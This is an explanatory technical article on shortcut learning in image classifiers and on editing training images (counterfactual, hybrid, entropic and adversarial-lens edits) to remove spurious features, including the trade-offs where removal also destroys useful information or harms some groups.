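# Editing training images to remove spurious features: counterfactual, hybrid and high-entropy images, and the loss of useful information

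## Shortcuts in image data and the kinds of edited image used against them

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. Training adjusts the network's weights until these probabilities agree with the labels on a set of example pictures. This procedure does not specify which part of the picture the network should use. If the cows in the training photographs nearly always stand on grass, a network can score well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such failures.

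Researchers have tried changing how much each training image counts and changing the network. The methods described here change the images instead. A program makes altered copies of the training images, in which the misleading cue is missing, random or borrowed from another class, and the classifier trains on those copies. It is difficult to alter a cue, such as the grass around a cow, without also damaging the object the classifier should recognize.

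### A digit and its colour

Most of the ideas are easiest to see on coloured digits. MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and even modest networks classify them almost perfectly. In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2023) gave each of the ten digits in the training set its own colour, without exception, so every 3 might be red and every 7 green. They trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on these images in the ordinary way. It reached 100% accuracy on held-out digits with the same colouring, but only 18.8% on test digits that all had the average of the ten training colours, where guessing gives about 10%. The same network reaches 99.4% when trained on the original greyscale digits, so it can learn to classify by shape, but it had learned little, if any, of this from the coloured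 ones.

Some of the drop could occur because the average colour is new to the network. Other versions of the test avoid this. In *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020), the test digits take their colours at random from the ten training colours, so only the pairing of colour and digit is new. *Neural Redshift* (2024) describes a variant with two test sets, one where only the colour matches the label and one where only the digit does. Comparing the two scores shows which cue the model relies on.

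In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) found that a spurious correlation did harm only when the misleading cue was easier to learn than the intended one. They trained networks to name either the colour or the digit in images where the two almost always agreed, then tested them on a balanced set. The network that named the colour scored 99.97%, against 100% after training on balanced data. The network that named the digit scored 50.34%, against 96.41%. The harm was visible early in training, when the error on images with the usual pairing dropped quickly to near zero while the error on the exceptions rose, falling only later.

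Networks rely on shortcuts partly because training adjusts them in response to error. Once colour alone gives nearly every training image the right label, little error remains to push the network towards shape. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation, the subject of *Gradient Starvation* (2020). *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) summarises the theorem behind it, which states that a stronger first feature lowers the network's response to a second one. It also notes that the proof does not explicitly show gradients shrinking over the course of training.

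The same thing happens when the background only partly predicts the label. In an experiment from *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), the training set shows digits 0 to 4 with inverted colours, on a white background, and digits 5 to 9 on the usual black. The background shows which half of the digits an image belongs to, and the network must use shape to identify the digit within that half. When the test images swap backgrounds, the network classifies most 4s as 9s and most 3s as 5s, because it has learned little more about shape than it needed to tell apart digits with the same background.

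### Four terms

A *spurious feature* is an image property, such as the red of the 3s, that predicts the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. The *task-relevant content* is the part of the image that makes its label correct, here the shape of the stroke. A *shortcut* is an easily learned predictive cue that a network uses instead of harder ones. A *counterexample* is a training image that lacks the shortcut usual for its class, such as a green 3. Papers also call counterexamples bias-conflicting or minority samples.

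Researchers use the term "spurious feature" in different ways. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a feature merely correlated until a classifier picks it up, spurious once it does, and harmful if the feature alone triggers the class. For example, a bird feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Several classifiers label a feeder "hummingbird" even when there is no bird near it or when there are bees on it.

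A shortcut is not always spurious. Colour, for example, is an easy and valid cue for sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Training data alone cannot show whether a shortcut is valid. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy dataset of stars and moons, where stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separate the two classes, and a simple fully connected network learns to use position. Nothing in the data shows that shape was the intended rule. Every method for editing images therefore has to add such knowledge from outside the data, whether as a mask around the object, a named attribute, or an assumption that whatever the network learns first should be removed.

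### Giving rare counterexamples more weight

If a few green 3s exist, the obvious remedy is to make them count for more, and the usual methods do this without anyone labelling the colours. Nam and colleagues train two networks side by side. The loss of one exaggerates whatever is easy, so it becomes a colour detector. The other learns from images weighted by

W(x) = L_B(x) / (L_B(x) + L_D(x)),

where L_B is the colour detector's loss on the image and L_D is the second network's. If a green 3 costs the colour detector 4 and the second network 1, its weight is 0.8. A red 3 with losses of 0.01 and 0.5 gets about 0.02. With counterexamples making up only 0.5% of the coloured digits, the method raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 35.34% to 63.39%.

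Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) simplify the recipe in *Just Train Twice*. They train one model briefly, collect the training images it gets wrong, then train a second model that sees those images many times over. They measure worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature where the model does worst. Averaged over four image and text tasks, the method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and a method that uses group labels for every training example.

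Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice both find counterexamples by looking for training images that a model gets wrong. When colour predicts the digit in every training image, as when every 3 is red, a model that relies on colour makes no such errors. Liu and colleagues stop training the first model in Just Train Twice early, partly because a model that fitted every image would leave no errors to use. But if the training set has no counterexamples, stopping early can only turn up images that are hard for some unrelated reason. Duboudin and colleagues tested both methods on their coloured digits and got 9.8% accuracy with Learning from Failure and 12.5% with Just Train Twice, no better than ordinary training.

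Waterbirds, a benchmark made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, gives the same result. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 240 counterexamples: 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) tested Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains a network's last layer on data balanced across the groups. Worst-group accuracy with this method was 90.7% with the counterexamples and 15.1% without them. With ordinary training it fell from 74.9% to 33.4%, which was still well above Deep Feature Reweighting without the counterexamples.

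Even when a dataset contains counterexamples, a handful of them gives a model little to learn from. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, point out that 56 upweighted images still don't cover the variety of waterbirds on land, and that each further shortcut splits the data into smaller groups. Weighting methods can also treat mislabelled images as counterexamples. When Duboudin and colleagues gave random labels to 1% of their coloured digits and kept the colouring the same at test time, the accuracy of Learning from Failure dropped to 63.9%, while that of ordinary training stayed at 99.2%. Just Train Twice was unaffected, so the weakness depends on the weighting scheme.

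### Three edits of one red 3

Editing relies on the fact that the training images already contain the information the classifier should have learned. A red 3, for example, still has the shape of a 3. A program can therefore create the missing counterexamples from the existing images.

A *counterfactual image* is a version of an image in which a chosen factor changes and the rest is meant to stay the same. If the factor is colour, a red 3 becomes a green 3 with the same stroke, slant and thickness, and the label is still 3. This works well if one knows that colour is the problem.

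A *hybrid image* combines the content of one training image with the shortcut of another. For example, the red 3 and a green 7 can be used to generate a 3 in that 7's green. On coloured digits the result may look just like the counterfactual, but the green comes from a second training image, so nobody has to specify "colour" or pick a new value for it. The method does need a network that can tell an image's shortcut from its content, which is a demanding requirement. With enough hybrids, 3s occur in all ten colours and colour stops predicting the digit.

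An *entropic image* is an image generated to make a classifier's prediction as close to uniform over the classes as the constraints allow. For the red 3, this might be a 3 in a blend of the ten class colours, which a classifier that relies on colour cannot assign to any particular digit. If that classifier is then trained to label such images as 3, it has to learn from shape. Duboudin and colleagues also keep the original images in the training set, on the grounds that the shortcut may be a legitimate cue.

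"Close to uniform" has a standard measure. If a classifier gives class i the probability p_i, the entropy of its prediction is

H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i,

here with natural logarithms. A prediction that puts everything on one class has entropy 0. With ten classes the maximum is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, which occurs when each class gets 0.1. If one class gets 0.9 and the other nine share the remaining 0.1 equally, the entropy is about 0.54: the large term contributes 0.09 and the nine small ones together 0.45. A classifier split evenly between two digits has entropy ln 2 ≈ 0.69, still far below the maximum, so an image that merely confuses 3 with 8 does not count as highly entropic.

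Low entropy means that a classifier's prediction is confident, not that it is correct. For example, *Gradient Starvation* tested a network, trained in the ordinary way on coloured digits, on images with no digit information and with the match between colour and label reversed. The network's accuracy and entropy were both low, meaning it was confident in its wrong predictions.

### Counterfactuals that explain a classifier

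The word "counterfactual" has a second, easily confused use in this literature. In work on explaining classifiers, it means an edit made to find out what a trained network responds to. For example, one might look for a small, realistic change to the red 3 that makes the network classify it as a 7. If the network classifies by colour, turning the digit green is enough. The resulting image may be identical to the training counterfactual above, but an explanatory edit succeeds when the prediction changes, whereas a training edit succeeds when the chosen factor has changed and the old label is still true. Neuhaus and colleagues note that explanatory edits are also hard to produce because they resemble adversarial examples, which are tiny pixel changes that alter a network's prediction without altering anything a person would notice.

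Edited images can be used to measure a classifier's reliance on a cue without training the classifier on them. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) pair each image with a copy that lacks one cue. They take the classifier's score for the answer it gave on the original image and subtract its score for the same answer on the copy. A positive difference means that the classifier relies on the cue, even if its final answer stays the same.

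Bender and colleagues use the same edited images to expose a shortcut and to train against it. Their method generates explanatory counterfactuals, and a teacher, either a person or another model, judges whether the class has really changed. The green 3 that the network now classifies as a 7 is still a 3, so it goes back into the training set with that label.

### Large pretrained models

Recent tests suggest that many models trained on hundreds of millions of varied images still rely on shortcuts. Roder and Schweighofer ran several large models on Waterbirds without further training. CLIP, a 2021 model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%. SAM 3, a 2025 model built to segment objects, had 38.0%. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, reached 70.6% when its prompt told it to ignore the background, but did significantly worse without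 that instruction.

CLIP's overall accuracy on Waterbirds was only 60.0%, so it may simply be poor at telling waterbirds from landbirds. On Spawrious, a benchmark of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 92.4%. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison, which used an image-editing model to place each object from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, with almost no change for some classes and drops of more than 50 points for others. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, however, the paper attributes only 9.1% of CLIP's errors to the background, compared with 46.6% to confusion between similar-looking classes.

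Some shortcuts are invisible, so a person looking through the training set for features to edit out would not find them. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed ImageNet with 22 different JPEG settings and tied each class to one setting, varying the strength of the tie. With stronger ties, the trained network did worse on ordinary test images and better on images recompressed by the same scheme, so it was using the compression as a cue. Weak ties of this kind already exist in ImageNet, and large pretrained encoders, including CLIP, carry measurable traces of them.

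## Why removing a shortcut can also remove what the task needs

Since people cannot list every shortcut in advance, one option is to let a second network look for them. An *editing network* takes an image and returns an altered one. It trains against the classifier: the classifier adjusts to lower its loss on the edited images, and the editing network adjusts to raise it. Suzuki (2022), in *TeachAugment*, writes this contest as

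max_φ min_θ E[ L(f_θ(a_φ(x))) ],

where a_φ is the editing network, f_θ the classifier and L its loss. Suzuki points out that without further constraints the edited images are often meaningless, for example completely black or pure noise.

### The grey image

Suppose the classifier retrains until it can do no better on the edited images. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, its lowest possible average loss is H(Y|T(X)), the uncertainty about the label Y that remains after seeing the edited image T(X). This cannot exceed H(Y), the uncertainty before seeing the image, which is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for ten equally common digits. If the editing network is scored by the loss it causes, it can reach this maximum by returning the same plain grey square for every input. The useful edit, which turns red 3s and green 7s into greyscale 3s and 7s, is among the worst by this measure, because the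 classifier relearns the digits from their shapes and its loss falls close to zero.

Freezing the classifier does not solve this. The editing network can then raise the classifier's loss by swapping colours, so that 3s come out green and 7s red. The colours still identify the digits, so the next classifier trained on these images learns the new colour pairing. Duboudin and colleagues report that maximising the entropy of their first classifier, which never trains on the edited images, changes the shortcut without removing it. They therefore use a classifier that keeps learning from the edited images, and need extra constraints to stop the editing network from destroying everything in them.

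### Editing adds no label information

The *data-processing inequality* states that

I(T(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Here I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the mutual information, the amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the label. Since T(X) depends only on X, the information X carries about Y splits into two parts, I(X;Y) = I(T(X);Y) + I(X;Y|T(X)). The second part is what the original image adds once the edited image is known. It cannot be negative, so I(T(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). The inequality also holds if the edit adds random noise or mixes in a second image, provided that these are drawn independently of the original image and its label. It does not cover an editing network that also receives the label, as the colour-changing network in *TeachAugment* does, because such a network could in principle write the class into the image.

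Each coloured-digit image contains the full 2.30 nats of information about its label (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Nearly all of this information is present in both the colour and the shape, so erasing the colour leaves nearly 2.30 nats, while erasing both leaves none. A good edit therefore helps only by changing which cue the model learns to use.

Under some measures, processing can create information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) counts only the information that a restricted family of models can extract, so decrypting a message creates usable information for a reader who could not break the code. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the same measure to datasets and notes that a transformation can only make existing information easier to use. This does not explain why editing the coloured digits helps, because a network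 that reads colour already extracts all 2.30 nats from the unedited training images.

### A budget measured in pixels

Every practical method limits how much the editing network may change an image. This limit is called the *edit budget*. If the budget is too tight, the shortcut stays in the image (*under-removal*). If it is too loose, the network also removes content the task needs (*over-removal*).

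Suppose a 32 by 32 pixel image has a 5 by 5 patch in the corner whose colour matches the class, and an object that covers 400 pixels. The patch takes up 2.4% of the image and the object 39%. Duboudin and colleagues built a dataset with patches like this from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A model trained on it in the ordinary way reached 10.3% accuracy, about the level of guessing, on test images whose patches all had the same average colour.

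With a budget of 1%, the editing network may change 10 pixels. At least 15 pixels of the patch keep their colour, which is enough to identify the class, and the object is barely touched. With 5% it may change 51 pixels, enough to paint out the whole patch and another 26 pixels, or 6.5% of the object, so the classifier has to learn from the object. With 50% it may change 512 pixels, enough to erase all 425 pixels of the patch and object, and the grey image is possible again. Some of the object survives at any budget below 425 pixels if the network erases the patch first, but an object with 300 pixels missing may be unrecognisable, so the useful range ends well before 425.

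This works because the shortcut is much smaller than the object. If the 25 pixels were a tumour and the 400 pixels were a hospital's stamp on the scan, the network could erase the tumour but not the stamp within a 5% budget.

*Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Minderer, Bachem et al., 2020) uses a penalty instead of a pixel count. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the original and edited pixels, multiplied by a weight, so whether an edit is "small" also depends on contrast. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all three colour channels by 0.5 adds 0.75 per pixel before weighting, which comes to 18.75 for the patch and 300 for the object. Erasing a faint watermark that covers 400 pixels, sixteen times as many as the patch, adds only 12 because each channel needs to change by only 0.1.

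### Cues that share the same pixels

Suppose the image is a red 3 whose stroke covers 150 pixels. Hiding the colour means changing all 150, because a single remaining red pixel would reveal it. Painting the stroke black to match the background changes the same 150 pixels, but removes the digit along with the colour. Any limit on the edited area that allows the colour to be erased therefore also allows the digit to be erased, and the blank image produces the higher loss. Damaging the shape takes fewer pixels than hiding the colour, since adding about 15 might turn the 3 into an 8.

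Hiding parts of the image does not separate the cues either, because every visible piece of stroke still has its colour. Duboudin and colleagues make this point about cropping and cutout, which blanks out random squares during training. When they limited the edit only by penalising pixel changes, accuracy on the coloured digits was well below their full method's at every entropy weight they tried.

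### What each limit assumes

Limiting the area an edit can cover, or how much it can change the pixels, assumes that the shortcut is small or faint. Methods that edit only a chosen region, such as everything outside a mask around the object, assume that the shortcut lies inside that region and the task-relevant content lies outside it.

Minderer and colleagues also assume that the features a network exploits first are the ones an editing network can most easily attack. Their method depends on this assumption more than it might seem from the grey-image argument, because if the classifier could relearn perfectly from shape, erasing only the colour would gain the editing network nothing in the long run. The editing network would gain only while the classifier still depended on colour, or if shape predicted the label somewhat less well. The assumption fails when the easiest cue is also the one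 the task needs.

*MaskTune* (2022) makes a similar assumption. It masks the parts of the input that a trained model relied on, then trains the model further. The paper proves that the model after masking is at least as complex as the model before it, provided that training always picks the least complex model that fits and that both models fit the training data perfectly. This does not guarantee that the later model has found the intended cue. Large networks can fit completely random data, as the paper notes, so a model could satisfy the theorem by memorising images whose useful content the mask had removed.

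Suzuki limits the edits by requiring that a second model, the teacher, still recognise the edited image. The editing network maximises the classifier's loss minus the teacher's loss, which removes the incentive to return plain grey. On a constant image with ten equally common classes, no model can have an average loss below ln 10. A retrained classifier reaches ln 10 and the teacher's loss is at least as high, so the difference is zero or negative. The teacher is either a model trained beforehand with standard image alterations or a running average of the classifier's own weights. But on the coloured digits, either teacher could end up recognising 3s by their redness, and the limit would then discourage the editing network from removing the colour.

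### Why the training data cannot settle the choice

Nothing in the toy dataset of stars and moons showed which cue was intended. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. For any joint distribution of images and labels produced by one set of causes, another set with different stable features produces exactly the same data.

Their example uses two digit shapes, two colours and two labels. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. One explanation is that shape determines the label, with some noise, while colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time, depending on where the data came from. The other is that colour determines the label, while the agreement between shape and label varies between 70% and 80%. When data from the different sources are pooled in equal parts, both explanations give the same frequencies. Both cues agree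 with the label in 63.75% of cases, only colour does in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%.

Lin and colleagues built both versions and tested each on images where the misleading cue matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training scored 14.5% when shape was the true cue and 80.1% when colour was. EIIL, which uses a first model's errors to guess which images belong together, scored 67.2% and 17.8% in the same two cases. Only invariant risk minimisation did reasonably well on both, with 66.4% and 84.7%. It looks for cues whose relation to the label stays the same across sources, or *environments*, and it was given the environment of each image.

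Knowing the environments is not always enough to identify the stable features. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show that, in a simplified linear model with normally distributed data, even unlimited data may not identify them if the spurious features behave the same way in every environment. They also construct cases where the data identify the stable feature but no fast algorithm can find it. This second result is a worst case and relies on the unproven assumption that a related problem is hard.

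Minderer and colleagues train networks to tell which way up a photograph is, so that the networks learn features for later use on other tasks. Watermarks and dogs' eyes both make the orientation easy to tell. A later task of naming objects doesn't require the watermarks but may well require the eyes, and someone might also want to build a watermark detector. Minderer and colleagues therefore combine features learned from both unedited images and images with the shortcuts removed.

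### Perfect removal can still lower accuracy

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even if everything else is left intact. Earlier work had suggested that accuracy may drop because the remaining features are too noisy to predict the label alone, or because the removal damages them. Khani and Liang study a setting that rules out both explanations.

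Each example has d core features, z, which determine the target exactly: y = θ*·z. The spurious feature is also a fixed combination of the core features, s = β*·z, so it adds no information. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, a choice motivated by results on where gradient descent converges. The *full model* uses z and s, and the *core model* uses only z.

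Let θ* = (2, 2) and β* = (1, α), and let the only training example be z = (1, 0), with s = 1 and y = 2. The core model learns the weights (2, 0), whose squares sum to 4. The full model can fit the same example with weight 1 on the first feature and weight 1 on s, whose squares sum to 2. On new data, s = z₁ + αz₂, so the full model predicts 2z₁ + αz₂, while the core model predicts 2z₁ and the true value is 2z₁ + 2z₂. With α = 1 and a test point z = (1, 1), the right answer is 4, the full model gives 3 and the core model gives 2. With α = −1, the full model gives 1 and the core model still gives 2, so removing s helps. In this example, the full model is more accurate whenever α is between 0 and 4.

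Training never showed the second feature varying, so the core model ignores it. The spurious feature carries a guess about it, which may be good or bad. In general, if w is the full model's weight on s, the two squared errors differ by

Error(full) − Error(core) = w²B − 2wA.

B measures how much s varies at test time in directions that the training data never covered, and A measures how s and y vary together in those directions. Removing s raises the error if A has the same sign as w and w is not too large. A and B depend on the core features in the test data, so checking s and y alone cannot show whether removing s will raise the error. Khani and Liang prove that the full model can be more accurate than the model without s even when s and y are independent in both training and test data, so balancing a dataset does not guarantee that removing s is harmless.

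### Who bears the loss

A version with three features shows how removal can help one group and harm another. Let θ* = (2, 2, 2) and β* = (1, 2, −2), and let the training example be z = (1, 0, 0). The core model's weights are again 2 on the first feature and 0 on the others. The full model's effective weights are (2, 2, −2). Its weight on the second feature is correct and its weight on the third is off by 4, whereas the core model's weights on both are off by 2. Removing s therefore hurts groups that vary mainly in the second feature and helps those that vary mainly in the third. (One sentence in the paper reverses these two groups, but the paper's own weights support the order given here.) If the second and third features are uncorrelated, removal raises the overall error when the second has more than three times the variance of the third.

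Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. In an example with two spurious features, each has a weight of 2/3. Deleting the second raises the weight of the first to 1 and moves the model's effective weight on one core feature from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, also reports that reducing one shortcut increased dependence on others.

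Khani and Liang then tested small neural networks on real data. One task, with 1,000 labelled examples from the celebrity portrait collection CelebA, was to predict whether the person in a photograph was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was a separate input indicating whether the person was wearing earrings.

| Group | Share of data | With earrings input | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
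|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Average accuracy fell by only one point, but it fell by almost 11 points for people wearing both and rose by almost 26 for people wearing only earrings. Accuracy fell for the groups in which the presence or absence of earrings had helped predict the right answer. In toxic comment detection, where the spurious features were identity words, accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic comments containing "gay" and rose by 19 on non-toxic ones.

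The full model had higher average accuracy but was less robust to changes in the earrings input. When Khani and Liang chose the worse value of that input for each photograph, the full model's accuracy dropped to 66.7%, while the core model's stayed at 82.5%. Removing a feature also does less harm when there is more training data. On a task with pairs of digits, the gap between the two models narrowed as the training set grew.

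In the CelebA test, Khani and Liang withheld the earrings input but did not edit the photographs, so any earrings remained visible. An editing network that painted them out could cause further harm beyond what this test measured.

### Self-training as a remedy

Khani and Liang's remedy needs extra unlabelled examples. The full model, which uses s, predicts labels for them. A new model that doesn't use s then trains on both the real and the predicted labels. In the two-feature example, an unlabelled point z = (0, 1) has s = α, so the full model predicts α. The new model learns from this to put weight α on the second feature, so its predictions match the full model's.

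In the linear setting, self-training also copies the full model's mistakes, including the wrong sign on the third feature in the three-feature example. The networks did better than the theory suggests. On CelebA, the self-trained model recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept nearly all of the gain for people wearing only earrings. This required 50,000 unlabelled photographs, all with the earrings input available. On the toxic comments, the self-trained model recovered only about half of the loss, partly because some words are toxic only in combination with particular identities.

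### Removal that damages other features

Removing a concept from a network's internal features usually alters other features too, unlike deleting one input column. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show this in text models for iterative null-space projection, a method that trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted concept, deletes the direction this classifier uses, and repeats.

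Suppose a representation has one coordinate for a person's profession and one for gender, and we want to remove gender. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the two are correlated among the hardest cases, the gender classifier also puts some weight on profession, even when gender alone would give perfect accuracy. Suppose it uses the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Deleting that direction leaves the single value 0.8 × profession − 0.6 × gender. Two people with profession 1 and gender values of −1 and 2 now get 1.4 and −0.4, so a classifier that splits at zero assigns them different professions. The deletion has removed too little of gender and too much of profession. A second round deletes the only remaining direction, which leaves no information, as with the grey image. In their experiments, stronger correlations made the method remove more of the task's features, until the task classifier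 performed at chance.

Some spurious features are also part of what the task needs. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) used the same projection method to remove two cues from text representations. Removing punctuation had little effect on accuracy, while removing word overlap between two sentences caused a large drop. The paper attributes this drop to the way word overlap combines with other necessary features, since removing it also removes those combinations.

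Later methods for text keep more of the information the task needs but give up the guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the concept. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) aims to keep both the information and the guarantee.

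## Adversarial editing networks with a limit on how much they may change

Minderer and colleagues designed their editing network, which they call a lens, for self-supervised learning, where a program produces the training labels and researchers later reuse the features a network learns from them. In the rotation task from the previous section, the program turns each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network has to name the angle. The task is meant to teach the network to recognise objects, but the network can tell the angle just as well from a watermark.

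### How the lens works

The lens sits between the image and the feature network. It is a U-Net, which shrinks an image in stages to a coarse map and then enlarges it again, copying fine detail from the first half of the network to the second. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the coarsest map is 14 by 14, and a single filter there covers about 48 by 48 pixels of the image. The lens adds its output to the original image, so it changes nothing if its weights are all zero. It has 3.87 million parameters, less than a sixth of the 23.5 million in the feature network.

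The two networks train together. The feature network learns to name the angles of the edited photographs, while the lens adjusts its own weights to lower

L_lens = L_adv + λ L_rec.

L_rec is a *reconstruction loss*, a penalty on the difference between an output and the image it should reproduce. Here it is the squared pixel distance from the previous section. L_adv falls as the task becomes harder for the feature network, and λ sets how much harder a given pixel change must make the task to be worth making.

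Minderer and colleagues considered two versions of L_adv. One is the task loss with its sign reversed, which works for any task. The other needs a classification task. It takes the class that the feature network considers least likely for the edited image, y_LL, and pushes the prediction towards it:

L_adv = −log p(y_LL | edited image).

The reversed loss and the least-likely loss can give the lens very different gradients. Suppose the feature network gives the correct angle a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. With the reversed loss, the gradient on the correct angle's score has size 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, and the gradients on the other scores are smaller still. With the least-likely loss, the gradient on the last angle's score has size 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The lens therefore learns slowly from the reversed loss when the feature network is confident, as it will be when a shortcut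 is present. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports a similar problem with an editor scored by how far it moved a classifier's predictions. After 200 training steps, the editor had changed only 0.4% of the predicted classes, and it needed a version of the score that scaled down the classifier's confidence.

### Planted arrows and colour fringes

Minderer and colleagues planted two shortcuts in CIFAR-10 to check that a lens can find them. One was a small arrow in the corner that always pointed the same way relative to the picture, so its direction revealed the rotation. The other shifted the colour channels against each other, like the coloured fringes that camera optics leave along edges. They trained a network on the rotation task, froze its features, and fitted a logistic regression on them to classify the objects in the photographs.

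The lens raised accuracy from 17.8% to 76.8% with the arrow and from 19.3% to 73.5% with the colour fringes. Features learned from clean images gave 81.8%. The gaps of 5.0 and 8.3 points could come from traces of the shortcut or from damage to the photographs, and these accuracies do not distinguish between the two.

The lens in this test was a plain stack of five blocks that kept the image at full size, rather than a U-Net. It could still remove colour fringes, a shortcut that ran through the whole image. The fringes change most pixels only slightly, so the squared penalty for undoing them is small.

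### Gains on ImageNet

The larger tests used ImageNet photographs and four self-supervised tasks: predicting rotation, matching altered copies of the same photograph (Exemplar), predicting where one patch of an image lies relative to another, and finding the original order of nine shuffled patches (Jigsaw). The table gives the accuracy of a logistic regression on the frozen features for naming objects in ImageNet and scenes in Places205, another image collection.

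| Training task | ImageNet, no lens | ImageNet, lens | Places205, no lens | Places205, lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 46.6% | 48.6% | 39.2% | 40.6% |
| Exemplar | 43.7% | 46.1% | 41.2% | 42.4% |
| Relative patch location | 40.2% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Jigsaw | 37.2% | 40.9% | 39.0% | 40.9% |

The gains are consistent but much smaller than with the planted shortcuts. They may also be slightly overstated, because Minderer and colleagues tried five values of λ for each task and reported the best. The lens did better in all eight comparisons than the fast gradient sign method, which computes a one-step adversarial change for each image separately and whose own setting was also tuned over five values. The closest result was 42.1% against 41.9%.

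The lens had more to correct in messier data, such as a million YouTube video frames containing channel logos, credits and black bars. Features learned from these frames gave lower accuracy than features learned from ImageNet, and the lens recovered about half of that gap on ImageNet classification.

The lens did not help SimCLR, a stronger method that also learns by matching altered copies of a photograph. SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy was 68.9% without the lens and lower with it at every λ. The lens mostly blurred the images and reduced their colour saturation, which SimCLR's hand-designed alterations already do. When Minderer and colleagues switched those alterations off, the lens improved accuracy, but not beyond that of the full method.

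On a benchmark of 19 other tasks, the lens raised SimCLR's mean score from 48.8 to 51.5. Scores rose by more than six points on tasks about scene structure but fell by about one point on tasks with natural photographs, probably because colour and fine texture help to classify those photographs.

### What the lens erases from a dog

The lens returns an ordinary image, so we can see what it changed. Minderer and colleagues trained several lenses on the rotation task with different values of λ and applied them to a photograph of a dog. At λ = 2560, the strictest setting they show, the lens altered the eyes and nose. At λ = 320, it also altered the legs.

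This order reflects how much each feature helps to predict the angle, relative to how many pixels must change, and by how much, to hide the feature. Whether the feature is spurious has no effect on the order. Eyes and a nose are excellent targets because they are small, high in contrast and nearly always the same way up, but they are also good evidence that the animal is a dog.

What a lens changes also depends on the contents of its training dataset. Minderer and colleagues compared a lens trained on ImageNet with one trained on the YouTube frames. The images that the ImageNet lens changed most relative to the YouTube lens all showed dogs, which are overrepresented in ImageNet. Those that the YouTube lens changed most relative to the ImageNet lens mostly had strong horizontal and vertical edges, perhaps because many of its training frames had black bars.

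### Joining edited and unedited features

To avoid losing useful details that the lens removes, Minderer and colleagues train the feature network on both edited and unedited images, except in the Exemplar task, where they ran out of memory. After training, they run each image through the network once with the lens and once without it, then concatenate the two sets of features as input to the logistic regression. If the lens has painted over a dog's eyes, the regression can still use the features from the unedited image.

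The joined features contain at least as much information as either half, but they may contain less than the features of a network trained without a lens. A single network produces both halves, and part or all of its training used edited images, so it may have learned to detect eyes less well than it otherwise would.

Joining contributed little to the accuracies in the table. For a fair comparison, Minderer and colleagues gave the networks without a lens two identical copies of their features, which alone raised ImageNet accuracy for rotation from 45.9% to 46.6%. They also compared the networks using a single set of features each, taken only from edited images for the lens. The lens still raised accuracy by 1.1 points for rotation, 2.3 for Exemplar, 1.6 for relative patch location and 3.6 for Jigsaw. Joining therefore added about 0.9 points to the gain for rotation and 0.2 or less for the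 others. On Places205, it added between 0.25 and 0.85 points.

The shortcut also survives in the unedited half of the joined features. This does little harm when a watermark reveals the rotation but doesn't help predict the object's class, because the logistic regression then gains nothing by using it. If the watermark also predicts the class, the regression can use it through the unedited features. On the coloured digits, joining the features would bring back the colour along with any parts of the shape that the lens had damaged.

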